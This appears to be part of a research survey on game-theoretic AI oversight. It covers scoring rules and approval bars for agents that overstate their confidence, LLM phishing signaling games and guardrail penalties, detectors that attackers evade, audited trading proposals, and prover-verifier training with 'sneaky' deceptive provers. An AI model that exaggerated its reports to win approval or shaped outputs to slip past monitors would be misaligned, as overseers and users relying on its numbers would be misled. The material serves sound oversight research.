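In Arghal and colleagues' game, only the risk to its reputation discouraged the coding agent from overstating its confidence. A receiver that later learns how each task turned out can also score every report for accuracy. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study what happens when an agent is scored this way but a high report also wins it permission to act.

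### How a score makes lying costly

Suppose an agent knows that it would succeed at a task with probability p, and it reports a probability r. Once the outcome is known, it loses (1 − r)² if the task succeeded and r² if it failed. This is the *Brier score*, written as a loss. The average loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the agent's average loss is smallest when it reports p. A report that is 0.2 too high raises that loss by 0.04.

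A *scoring rule* pays an agent for a probability report according to the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if the agent's expected payment is highest only when the report matches its true belief. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) notes that multiplying a strictly proper rule by a positive number or adding a constant keeps it strictly proper. One strictly proper rule is the *log score*, which pays the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome.

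If the agent cares only about its score, the receiver needs no assumptions about what type of agent it faces. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026) analyses an oversight scheme of this kind, in which reporting honestly is the best strategy for every type, whatever the mix of types. However, scores differ in how much effort they encourage. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that an expert who can flip a coin before forecasting its behaviour will report honestly under any proper score, but will flip it more times under some scores than others.

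### An expert with a stake in the decision

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor who must hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. She rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is high enough. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains a little if she rents it.

Suppose the mayor's threshold is 0.6, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.5, and the rental is worth 0.04 to him on the scale of the Brier score. Reporting 0.6 lowers his expected score by 0.1² = 0.01 but gains him 0.04 from the rental, so he exaggerates. The mayor can prevent this by deducting 0.04 from his payment whenever she rents the hall, so that his total payoff depends only on his accuracy. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert is a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from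 the decision.

Lovén and Tarkoma keep the stake but remove the deduction. They argue that an AI agent has no budget to deduct from, and that training may have fixed its rewards before the overseer encounters it. The overseer can then choose only which reports to approve.

### Where to set the bar

Their game has the following order:

1. The receiver fixes an approval rule, which gives a probability of approval for each possible report.
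2. The agent learns p, its chance of success, and reports r.
3. The receiver approves or refuses according to the rule.
4. The receiver observes the outcome and the agent receives its score.

The agent receives a prize for approval. How much error it would accept in its report to win approval depends on the size of the prize relative to the weight it puts on accuracy. If this ratio is 0.04 under the Brier score, the agent would accept an error of up to 0.2.

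Suppose also that an approved task is worth 2 to the receiver if it succeeds and −3 if it fails, and refusing is worth 0. Approving an agent of type p is then worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, which is positive when p is above 0.6. If all values of p are equally common, a receiver that could see p would gain an average of 0.40 per request.

The obvious bar is 0.6, but an agent with p = 0.45 can report 0.6 at a cost of 0.15² = 0.0225, which is less than the prize. Every agent down to p = 0.4 does the same. The receiver can allow for this by raising the bar:

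| Bar | Agents who win approval | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | p above 0.4 | 0.300 |
| 0.7 | p above 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | p above 0.6 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | p above 0.7 | 0.375 |

With the bar at 0.8, an agent at the break-even point of 0.6 would lose exactly 0.04 by reporting 0.8, which is what approval is worth, so it is indifferent between reporting 0.8 and reporting honestly. Agents below 0.6 would lose more than approval is worth, so they report honestly. Agents between 0.6 and 0.8 all report 0.8, and agents above 0.8 report honestly because they already clear the bar. The receiver makes the same decisions as if it could see p.

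Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the *reserve*. Under the Brier score, it equals the break-even probability plus the square root of the prize, here 0.6 + 0.2. They prove that a reserve works for every strictly proper score, provided the prize is not too large. The reserve doesn't depend on how common each type is, so the receiver doesn't need to estimate how many agents are good. In the accept-or-reject example at the start of the report, by contrast, the share of good outputs determined whether the receiver accepted unmarked work.

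The approval bar must match the scoring rule in use. With a prize of 0.04 on the log score's scale, the bar should be about 0.73. A receiver that kept it at 0.8 would wrongly reject agents whose beliefs are between 0.6 and roughly 0.68.

The exaggeration does not harm the receiver, but it could mislead anyone else who uses the number. If all types are equally common, agents who report exactly 0.8 succeed only 70% of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a clinician who reads a triage score that an AI system produced partly to win approval. An insurer who based a premium on the reported risk would have the same problem.

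### Why sorting conflicts with honesty

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that all agents report honestly only if the receiver gives every report the same chance of approval, and such a rule doesn't sort the agents. Suppose instead that the approval probability rises smoothly with the report, at a rate s. Exaggerating by a small amount ε then raises the agent's expected prize by 0.04sε and lowers its accuracy score by ε². The gain exceeds the loss for any ε below 0.04s, so the agent exaggerates. If the approval probability jumps at some report, agents just below the jump exaggerate to reach it.

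The "endogeneity" in their title refers to the fact that the miscalibration comes from the receiver's own best rule. They mostly emphasize nonlinear rules, but a sloping linear rule distorts reports too. If the approval probability equals the report, agents exaggerate by 0.02, except near the top of the scale. A receiver who knows this can subtract 0.02 and recover the truth. But the rule sorts agents badly, since one with a 30% chance of success still wins approval 32% of the time.

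### When the prize is too large

A break-even agent can exaggerate by at most 0.4, from 0.6 to 1, and loses 0.16 by doing so. A reserve therefore exists only if the prize is at most 0.16. If the prize is 0.25, even a bar at 1 admits agents with p as low as 0.5.

Lovén and Tarkoma show that the receiver can still exclude everyone below 0.6 by approving 64% of reports of 1 and no other reports. This cuts the expected prize to 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, exactly what the break-even agent would lose by reporting 1. However, the receiver also refuses 36% of the agents it wants. With all types equally common, it gains 0.64 × 0.40 = 0.256 per request, whereas approving every report of 1 would gain it 0.375. The more permissive rule does better because the extra agents it approves are only slightly below the break-even point. The paper's proof covers only rules that reject essentially everyone below that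 point, and it leaves open which rule is best without that restriction.

A deduction like Boutilier's would be valuable here. If the receiver could deduct 0.25 from the agent's payoff for each approval, the agent would report honestly and a bar at 0.6 would earn the full 0.40. When the prize is below 0.16, the same deduction still makes reports honest but doesn't improve decisions.

Under the log score, a reserve exists for a prize of any size, because an agent that reports certainty and is wrong suffers an infinite loss. No training reward or payment can impose an infinite loss, and any cap on the loss would again limit the size of the prize.

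### How steep the rule must be

Software can apply a bar at exactly 0.8, but human reviewers may differ in strictness. Suppose a randomly chosen reviewer handles each request, and the agent knows only the distribution of the reviewers' bars. If the bars are spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.8, the approval probability rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over that range, with a slope of 10. Lovén and Tarkoma work out how steep such a rule has to be.

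To keep out agents just below 0.6, the approval probability at any report r between 0.6 and 0.8 can't exceed (r − 0.6)²/0.04. Otherwise the expected prize would be more than the exaggeration costs them. This limit is 25% at a report of 0.7 and 56% at 0.75. The approval probability must also reach 1 at 0.8, because agents just above 0.6 will not exaggerate any further than that. So from a report of 0.6 + x, where the probability is at most x²/0.04, the rule has to climb to 1 over a distance of 0.2 − x. The average slope over that stretch is at least

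(1 − x²/0.04) / (0.2 − x) = 5 + 25x,

which approaches 10 as x approaches 0.2. The *critical slope* is therefore 10. A rule that never rises faster than this can still sort perfectly, as the reviewers with bars between 0.7 and 0.8 do, but a rule with a lower maximum slope can't. For the Brier score in general, the critical slope is 2 divided by the gap between the reserve and the break-even probability.

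If the reviewers' bars are spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.8, the slope is only 5. An agent with p = 0.6 then reports 0.7 and is approved half the time. Reviewers approve some agents with p between 0.55 and 0.6 and refuse some between 0.6 and 0.7. If all types are equally common, these errors reduce the receiver's gain by about 0.006 per request, less than 2% of the possible gain. Setting a single bar at 0.6 reduces it by 25%, so the position of the bar matters much more than the steepness of the slope.

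This fits the paper's general result that, for slopes just below the critical one, the loss under the best available rule is proportional to the cube of the shortfall. Halving the shortfall therefore cuts the loss to about an eighth. The errors affect only agents near the break-even point, where a wrong decision causes little loss.

Scores other than the Brier score can require steeper approval rules. With a break-even probability of 0.4 and a reserve of 0.7, the log score needs a slope 11.6% higher.

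### Fixing the rule before the report

The receiver in this game chooses its rule first and can't change it later, which economists call a *Stackelberg* arrangement. It compares rules by working out how each type of agent would respond to them. It never has to interpret a report or decide what to believe about an unexpected one. Boutilier also prefers to design the payments in advance, and points out that a decision maker who tried to infer an expert's true beliefs from a biased forecast would generally remain uncertain about them.

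Suppose instead that the receiver decides after seeing the report. Babbling is no longer an equilibrium, unlike with cheap talk, because if the receiver ignored reports, agents would report honestly for the sake of the score, and the receiver would then want to use the reports. An approval bar at 0.8 can still be a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it depends on what the receiver would believe about reports that no one sends. For example, no one reports 0.7 in this equilibrium, and the receiver must believe that any agent who did would really be below 0.6. If the receiver took that report at face value, it would approve, and the bar at 0.8 would no longer be an equilibrium.

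Other bars can be equilibria too. With a bar at 0.75, agents between 0.55 and 0.75 all report 0.75. If all types are equally common, these agents succeed 65% of the time on average, so the receiver is willing to approve them as a group even though some fall below 0.6. The same reasoning supports any bar from 0.7 to 0.8, though this range depends on how common each type is. Without commitment, the receiver may therefore end up with a worse bar. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the reserve's position depends on the receiver moving first.

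In Kartik's model of lying costs, the receiver can't commit in advance to how it will respond to reports, and nearly every sender exaggerates to offset the discount it expects the receiver to apply. In the approval game, only agents between 0.6 and 0.8 exaggerate, because the receiver has committed not to reinterpret reports and because it only approves or rejects, so an agent that meets the approval threshold gains nothing by looking better. The approval game also gives the lying cost a specific source, the score.

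### Refused tasks and unknown outcomes

The model scores every report, including those the receiver refuses. This is reasonable in the mayor's case, because everyone can see whether it rained, wherever she held the ceremony. But if an overseer refuses to let an agent carry out a task, nobody may learn whether the agent would have succeeded. Boutilier notes that incentives become harder to design when the outcome is visible only after certain decisions, and he sets that case aside.

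In the example, if the receiver scores only approved reports, using the Brier loss, an honest agent with p = 0.8 expects to lose p(1 − p) = 0.16 if approved, which is more than the prize of 0.04. It would rather report a low probability and be refused. With a bar at 0.8, only agents above about 0.96 would seek approval. If the score were 1 minus the Brier loss, every agent would seek approval, including those certain to fail. Adding a constant to the score makes no difference when the receiver scores every report, but here it determines who seeks approval. A constant of 0.24 would bring the cut-off back to 0.6.

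The receiver could also try out some refused tasks in a sandbox, if the sandbox resembles the real setting closely enough. Lovén and Tarkoma cite earlier work on decision markets that keeps forecasters honest by giving every decision some chance of being taken. Doing that here would sometimes require the receiver to approve agents it expects to fail.

### An agent whose incentives come from training

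The receiver also has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, types as low as 0.5 can pass a bar of 0.8. If it is worth only 0.01, the same bar wrongly excludes types between 0.6 and 0.7. When all types are equally common, either mistake reduces the receiver's average payoff by 0.025 per request, about 6% of the possible gain.

Deducting the prize doesn't remove this problem. Boutilier shows that a decision maker who knows the expert's stake only to within some margin can limit the expert's gain from lying to that margin. But a small gain can make a fairly large lie worthwhile. If the prize is 0.04 and the receiver deducts 0.03, the agent is left with 0.01, which is enough to offset the penalty for exaggerating by 0.1.

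For a language model, both weights come from training, and the overseer may have no direct way to measure them, though outcomes give some evidence. If all types are equally common, agents reporting exactly 0.8 should succeed 70% of the time when the prize is 0.04 and 65% of the time when it is 0.09. Telling these apart takes many observations, because halving an exaggeration quadruples the number needed to detect it. A developer could reduce the prize by giving accuracy more weight in training. Quadrupling that weight would cut the prize from 0.04 to 0.01 and lower the reserve from 0.8 to 0.7.

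Lovén and Tarkoma report no experiment with language models, and they assume that the agent picks the best of all possible reports. Training that adjusts reports in small steps might not find the best one. Consider an agent with p = 0.65 that starts out honest and faces an approval threshold of 0.8. Reporting 0.66 or 0.70 makes it less accurate without getting it approved, so it may never discover that reporting 0.80 would be better for it. The receiver would then keep refusing an agent that it should approve.

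A gradual rule could help such an agent. Suppose the approval probability follows the limit derived earlier, (r − 0.6)²/0.04, up to 0.8. For an agent with p above 0.6, each small increase in the report up to 0.8 then gains more in expected prize than it loses in accuracy score, so training in small steps could lead the agent to the bar. An honest agent with p below 0.6 still loses if it exaggerates slightly. This rule and the bar at 0.8 lead to the same decisions when the agent compares every option, but the gradual rule seems safer if the agent learns to report through incremental training.

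## Prompt-level controls and imperfect detectors

A receiver can score a report for accuracy only if it later learns the truth. An email filter has to accept or reject a message based on its text alone, and the sender may have used a language model to write it. *LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026) models this situation. The sender picks a *semantic control*, such as a prompt, and the language model uses it to generate a message with some randomness. The receiver then scores the message and decides how to respond. Zhu applies this game to phishing, in which attackers use deceptive messages to obtain things like passwords.

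### Choosing a distribution instead of a message

In most of the games so far, the sender chose exactly what the receiver would see. A sender who picks a semantic control chooses only how likely each message is, so by chance a legitimate sender may send something that looks suspicious and a malicious sender may send something that doesn't.

Because of the randomness, the receiver is also no longer free to assume the worst about an unexpected message. If every message has some chance of appearing under every control, Bayes' rule always determines the receiver's belief.

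Two earlier papers also treat prompts as the players' choices. In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025), equilibrium is a condition on the prompts, and the language model produces the behaviour. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) extends the approach to a sender and a receiver that are both language-model agents, on the grounds that a finite list of messages can't capture the richness of natural language. An equilibrium over prompts can be weaker than a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because the receiver's prompt may be the best one available even if the language model sometimes responds badly to a message.

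### From scores to acceptance

Suppose a message has four relevant features. Each feature's score averages 0 under a benign control and 1 under a deceptive control. The scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, so their total averages 0 or 4 with a standard deviation of 2. Zhu approximates total scores with a normal distribution, which is reasonable when a total combines many small contributions, but less so when one feature dominates or when the features rise and fall together.

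The *likelihood ratio* of a score is its probability density under the deceptive control divided by its density under the benign one. In this example, a total score T has a likelihood ratio of e^(T − 2). Suppose that 80% of messages are benign, and that the receiver gains 1 by accepting a benign message and loses 2 by accepting a deceptive one. The receiver should accept if the odds that the message is deceptive are at most 1 to 2. Before it sees the score, those odds are 1 to 4, so it should accept if the likelihood ratio is at most 2, which means a total score of at most 2.69.

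A receiver who notices fewer features applies the same test to less information:

| Features noticed | Benign messages rejected | Deceptive messages rejected | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 9% | 74% | 0.63 |
| One | 12% | 42% | 0.48 |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |

Zhu treats the receiver's awareness as a type that determines which features the receiver perceives and uses. This gives a formal account of *systematic blindness*. In the example, a receiver cannot tell two controls apart if they produce the same distribution of the features it notices. Its likelihood ratio between them is then 1 for every message, even one that looks suspicious to someone else.

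A receiver who notices no features can't learn from the sender's messages alone, however many it sees. A receiver who notices one feature could learn as much by comparing four independent messages from the same sender as a fully aware receiver learns from one.

### Free controls and penalised ones

If all controls cost the same, a malicious sender can choose the one that best avoids the features receivers notice. The control then works like cheap talk, because using it costs a malicious sender no more than a legitimate one.

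*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) shows how a penalty changes this. The detector catches as many abnormal users as possible while limiting its false-alarm rate, which leads to a likelihood-ratio test. An attacker knows whether a user is normal or abnormal and can distort the user's messages before they reach the detector. Choosing the distortion is equivalent to choosing the messages' final distribution, so the attacker's choice resembles a semantic control. A real prompt is more limited, because it can't make a language model produce every distribution the sender might want.

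The attacker pays a penalty equal to λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the detector doesn't allow for distortion, the attacker's best strategy is to multiply the probability of every message that would raise an alarm by e^(−1/λ), then scale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A detector that would otherwise catch 74% of abnormal users now catches a share of

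0.74e^(−1/λ) / (0.74e^(−1/λ) + 0.26).

This is 51% when λ is 1, 28% when λ is 0.5 and about 2% when λ is 0.2. Hu and colleagues find that a detector designed with the attacker in mind does better, but still worse than one that faces no attacker. The attacker responds by blending the two original distributions, which makes them harder to tell apart.

In Zhu's game, guardrails can impose a similar penalty on deceptive controls. A guardrail could do this by making the sender spend time getting around refusals or by putting the sender's account at risk. The receiver usually can't impose such a penalty because it sees only the message. The company that runs the language model is better able to, but only for senders who use its service.

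### Why pooling can be benign

Zhu proposes three kinds of remedy: changing what receivers notice, penalising deceptive controls, and changing the mix of receivers. Suppose a malicious sender gains 1 from deceiving a receiver and nothing from a benign message, and guardrails impose a penalty of 0.5 on each message sent with the deceptive control. Receivers who notice one feature accept 58% of deceptive messages, so the deceptive control yields 0.58 − 0.5 = 0.08 per message on average. If receivers learn to notice all four features, they accept only 26%, and the malicious sender does better with the benign control. Raising the penalty above 0.58 has the same effect.

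When the sender can't tell receivers apart, aware receivers can protect unaware ones. If some receivers notice all four features and the rest notice none, the deceptive control is no longer worthwhile for the sender once more than 68% are fully aware. *Phishing for Phools in the Internet of Things* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) finds a similar effect when one sender broadcasts to an unknown number of receivers. Receivers that can detect deception may use active defences against the sender, which can reduce deception for those that can't.

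If malicious and legitimate senders all choose the benign control, they pool. In the earlier accept-or-reject example, pooling hurt the receiver because bad outputs remained bad whatever the sender said about them. Here the control also affects what the message does, so the receiver loses little by not knowing who sent a harmless message.

This calculation assumes that receivers keep rejecting high scores, but if every message were benign, a receiver would do better to accept them all. The deceptive control would then earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so benign pooling is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in this example only if the guardrail cost is at least 1. With a lower cost, receivers have to commit to their acceptance rules to sustain benign pooling, which is easier for an automated filter than for a person who hasn't seen a phishing message in months.

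In Zhu's numerical experiments, changing awareness and adding guardrail costs both reduced successful phishing attacks. The experiments also supported the normal approximation and examined how play develops when adversaries adapt. These results are evidence about the model's behavior. The size of any reduction among real users would depend on what they notice and how easily attackers can switch tools.

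### A detector with known error rates

A semantic control can change how often a detector catches the sender. An earlier paper, *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018), keeps the detector's error rates fixed, which makes it easier to see what a detector adds to cheap talk. The sender has one of two types and sends one of two costless messages. The detector raises an alarm with probability β if the message is false and α if it is true. The receiver sees the message and any alarm before acting. The detector can represent software, such as a phishing filter, or the signs people give off when they lie.

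In the paper's main application, the deceiver is a network's defender, which reverses the usual roles. Some of the defender's systems are real and others are *honeypots*, decoys meant to attract attackers. Real systems normally look busy and honeypots look idle, but the defender can run programs that make either kind look like the other. An attacker sees how busy a system looks, may notice signs of faking, and then attacks or withdraws. The attacker wants to attack real systems and avoid honeypots, and the defender wants the opposite.

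This game has no separating equilibrium. If only real systems looked busy, the attacker would attack every busy system, so the defender would make honeypots look busy too. Only a detector that never makes mistakes would prevent this. With any other detector, an attacker who was certain that every busy system was real would have to treat any alarm as false.

Pooling can also fail. Suppose 28% of systems are honeypots and the defender makes every system look busy. The detector's rates are β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. Its alarms are now the attacker's only evidence, and Bayes' rule gives these chances that a system is a honeypot:

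after an alarm: (0.28 × 0.9) / (0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.3) = 54%

without an alarm: (0.28 × 0.1) / (0.28 × 0.1 + 0.72 × 0.7) = 5%

In the paper's example, the attacker gains 22 from deciding correctly rather than wrongly when the system is a honeypot, and 15 when it is real. It therefore does better to attack when the chance of a honeypot is below 15/37, or about 41%. The attacker withdraws after an alarm and attacks otherwise, so it attacks only the 10% of honeypots that raise no alarm.

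The defender can do better by leaving a honeypot idle. If the attacker also treats alarms on idle systems as signs of lying, a false alarm will lead it to attack the honeypot 30% of the time. Pawlick and colleagues show that the attacker's other responses to an idle system also give the defender a reason to deviate. For example, if the attacker ignored alarms on idle systems, the defender could always fool it about one of the two types.

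If honeypots are rare enough, pooling is still possible. When they make up 10% of systems, an alarm raises the chance that a system is a honeypot to only 25%, so the attacker attacks anyway and the detector has no effect. With these payoffs and error rates, pooling is impossible when honeypots make up between 19% and 67% of systems.

### Mixed strategies and the choice of error rates

Within that range, both sides randomise. When 28% of systems are honeypots, the defender leaves 47% of honeypots idle and makes 9% of real systems look idle. The printed formulas in the paper's two theorems on mixed equilibria swap the error rates, but these figures follow from its derivation. The attacker trusts what it sees if there is no alarm, and acts against what it sees 83% of the time if there is one.

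The attacker then makes the wrong decision about each type of system with probability α/(α + β), which is 25%, whichever message the defender sends. The attacker's expected payoff therefore doesn't depend on the defender's strategy. This is useful if the sender is a language model, since its behaviour may not match any equilibrium.

A detector's error rates can affect how often the sender tells the truth without affecting how well the receiver does. Suppose both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad for the receiver, and neither sender type is rare. With a detection rate of β = 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of α = 0.3, 75% of messages are true. With β = 0.7 and α = 0.1, the gap between the rates is the same, but only 25% of messages are true. The receiver is wrong 25% of the time in both cases, because in the second it partly reads the messages in reverse. With β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the gap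 is again the same, but the receiver is wrong only 20% of the time. Numerical experiments by Pawlick and colleagues also suggest that, for a given gap, the receiver does best when false alarms and missed lies are equally likely.

A better honeypot detector for the attacker can even help the defender who deploys the honeypots. When honeypots make up 10% of systems, an attacker with a poor detector attacks every system. With a better one, it withdraws from some systems, including some real ones. The defender can gain from this because an attack on a real system hurts the defender much more than a missed chance to trap an attacker.

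A detector can also add information when lying carries a penalty. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception*, consider a sender with bias b who loses k(r − s)² by reporting r when the truth is s. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, the sender's reports can reveal the exact state only up to about 0.9, and most exaggerate it by close to 0.1. In the highest states, the sender always makes the highest possible report, as in Kartik's model, but here the receiver can use noisy evidence from an investigation to narrow down the state. With the same bias but no penalty for lying, the receiver could distinguish only two intervals of states.

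### Senders who always want acceptance

Pooling fails in the honeypot game partly because the defender wants the attacker to misjudge both types of system. A sender submitting AI outputs usually wants acceptance whatever their quality. Suppose half of outputs are good, every sender claims "this was checked", and the claim is true only for good outputs. A detector with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 leaves the receiver with these beliefs that an output is good:

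without an alarm: 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 7/8

after an alarm: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 1/4

The receiver's threshold is 2/3, so it accepts the claim unless there is an alarm. If it rejects outputs without the claim, no sender gains by omitting it. Pooling is therefore an equilibrium here, even though the types are equally common. The receiver's gain comes entirely from the detector and equals 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.25 per output, half of what it would earn if it could see quality directly.

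The result depends on the detector's error rates staying the same. With a false alarm rate of 30%, the receiver should accept unflagged claims only if the detector catches at least 65% of false claims. If senders found a control that cut the detection rate from 90% to 50%, a receiver who knew this would reject everything and earn 0, while one who still assumed 90% would keep accepting unflagged claims and lose 0.15 per output.

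## Submitted reasons and the cost of checking them

The receiver gets a detector's evidence without doing any work. When an AI system submits reasons with its output, such as a derivation or a test log, the receiver has to spend time or computing power to find out whether they hold. A receiver that checks every step may save little by using the AI, but one that checks only some may miss a false step.

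### Auditing some of the claims

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) have one language-model agent propose an action and another accept or reject it. The proposer attaches a *reasoning artefact*, made up of claims that software can check and a short text explaining them. In their experiment, a trader proposes a position to a risk manager. The trader can claim that it is hedging rather than speculating, that the position's risk and exposure to price changes are within set limits, and that it has a certain level of confidence.

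The risk manager can do only *bounded verification*. It audits a proposal with probability q, and each audit covers B of the four types of claim, chosen at random. It accepts proposals that pass and rejects those that fail. It also rejects proposals that are close to the limits and include no checkable claims.

Suppose the trader gains V by getting a forbidden position accepted and loses L if an audit exposes it. If audits expose false claims with overall probability p, lying yields (1 − p)V − pL on average. When true and false claims take equal effort to write, lying doesn't pay if

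p ≥ V/(V + L).

With V = 1 and L = 2, audits have to expose at least a third of false claims.

Bańka and Chudziak use *explanatory equilibrium* for a situation in which agents keep exchanging partly checkable reasons even though both reasoning and auditing are costly. They point out that this is not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The experimenters set the audit rate and the acceptance rule in advance, and deterrence depends on that commitment. A risk manager that expected no lies would have no reason to audit, and once it stopped, lying would be worthwhile again.

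GPT-4.1 played both roles, in 200 rounds for each of five random seeds. About half the rounds were ambiguous, meaning the position obeyed the limits but came within 8% of them. Without claims, the risk manager approved at most about 9% of ambiguous proposals. With claims, it approved about 96% or more at every audit rate, and no more than 1.2% of the proposals it approved broke the rules.

Much of the rise in approvals follows from the design. The rules made the risk manager reject ambiguous proposals without claims, and every ambiguous position was in fact allowed, so approving one was never a mistake. The low rate of bad approvals is more interesting, but deterrence doesn't explain it. When q is 0.3, audits can expose at most 30% of false claims:

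| Gain V and loss L | Exposure needed to deter lying | Most that audits could expose | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 33% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 30% | 0.4% |
| 1 and 4 | 20% | 30% | 0.0% |

Lying should have increased the payoff in the first two cases, but almost no forbidden positions were approved. With the payoffs in the first row, bad approvals also stayed below 1% when the risk manager never audited. GPT-4.1 may not have been strongly maximising the payoff in its prompt.

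Bańka and Chudziak also found that checking one claim per audit led to about as few bad approvals as checking all four, which they attribute to deterrence from random spot checks. But the one-claim audits never failed, while 26% of full audits did. If the trader's reports were similar in both cases, checking one of the four claims at random should have caught at least a quarter of those failures, unless they were inconsistencies between claims. The experiment also had no condition in which the trader gave its reasons only in free text, so it can't show how much the checkable format contributed.

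### Why the checker should choose its rule first

Developers can also train a checker together with the system that has to convince it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game between a powerful *prover*, which always argues for "yes", and a weaker *verifier*, which tries to give the correct answer. The goal is a protocol that is *complete*, meaning that some prover can convince the verifier whenever "yes" is correct, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when "yes" is wrong.

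In one of their tasks, the verifier has to detect whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier checks that location. If there is no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

Whether training should lead to such a protocol depends on the order in which the two sides choose their strategies. Anil and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The prover can prove the number's true value or send a blank message, but it can't prove a falsehood.

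- **Verifier first.** The verifier commits to saying "yes" only when it sees a proof that the number is 1. The prover's best response is to send that proof whenever it can, so every answer is correct.
- **Prover first.** The prover can commit to sending only blank messages, which leaves the verifier at 50%. Proofs would move the verifier to 100% half the time and to 0% the other half. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes", which becomes infinite at 0%, so the prover does better by revealing nothing.
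- **Both at once.** The protocol with proofs is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover. Neither side can get out of the bad equilibrium alone, as with babbling in cheap talk.

The verifier must also choose its rule before it sees the problem. Otherwise the best rule for each problem would be to state the right answer, and the verifier would learn nothing about judging proofs. Anil and colleagues compare eight orderings and show that an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound protocol only in the two where the verifier chooses first and sees the problem later.

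Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to GPT-4-family models solving grade-school mathematics problems. They rewarded the prover for writing convincing correct solutions in its "helpful" role and convincing wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. To approximate the verifier-first order, they alternated between training a smaller verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and training the prover against it.

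During training, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. The same process therefore also produced a more deceptive prover. Kirchner and colleagues prove that verifier-first equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols, but their proof assumes a prover that can carry out any strategy. Their training also needed problems with known answers.

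The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes how to avoid this tax by leaving the original solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The translations seemed easier to follow and accuracy didn't fall, but the researchers haven't yet measured the improvement with human readers. They add that the tax may also have arisen because the earlier provers couldn't reason before writing their proofs.

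*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes self-proving models, introduced by Amit and colleagues, in which a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the trained model about each answer. The verifier has to resist false claims from every possible prover, while the model only has to convince it often enough on typical inputs. This protects the receiver from provers unlike any in training, but someone must be able to write the verifier.

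### When the sender commits to a test

A sender that moves first sometimes reveals information. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a model Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender commits to a rule for revealing information before it learns its type, and it can't hide or change the result afterwards.

In the accept-or-reject example, half of the outputs are good, and the receiver accepts an output if it believes the probability that the output is good is at least 2/3. The sender does best by committing to a test that passes every good output and half of the bad ones. An output that passes has exactly a 2/3 probability of being good, so the receiver accepts 75% of outputs. A test that revealed quality perfectly would get only 50% accepted, and a claim the sender could make just as easily about a bad output would get none accepted. The receiver gains nothing from the lenient test, because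 its losses from accepting bad outputs cancel its gains from accepting good ones.

Hila applies Bayesian persuasion to chatbots, arguing that developers partly commit to a way of informing users when they decide what to reward in training. The fit is loose because users rarely know those rewards. A developer that published a fixed test suite and promised to release every result would fit Bayesian persuasion more closely.

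### Cheaper checks can lead to less disclosure

The receiver may also be able to run its own check after seeing the sender's test result. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) shows that making this check easier to run can leave receivers worse informed.

Suppose 10% of a vendor's AI tools suit its customers. Customers adopt a tool if it is at least 50% likely to suit them, and a wrong decision either way costs them 1. The vendor gains 1 per adoption. It can commit to a public test, at a cost of 2.5 times the variance of the beliefs the test produces. After seeing the result, each customer can run a trial that reveals whether the tool suits them. The cost of a trial is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across customers.

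The vendor's best test passes every suitable tool and one in nine of the others. It therefore passes 20% of tools, and half of those are suitable. Customers who can run a trial for less than 0.5 do so after a pass. The rest adopt without a trial. Now suppose that all trial costs halve:

| | Trials cost 0 to 1 | Trials cost 0 to 0.5, test kept | Trials cost 0 to 0.5, test dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
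| Customers who run a trial | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Customers who learn the truth | 90% | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions | 5% | 0% | 8% |
| Average loss, including trials | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| Adoptions | 15% | 10% | 2% |
| Vendor's payoff after test costs | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 |

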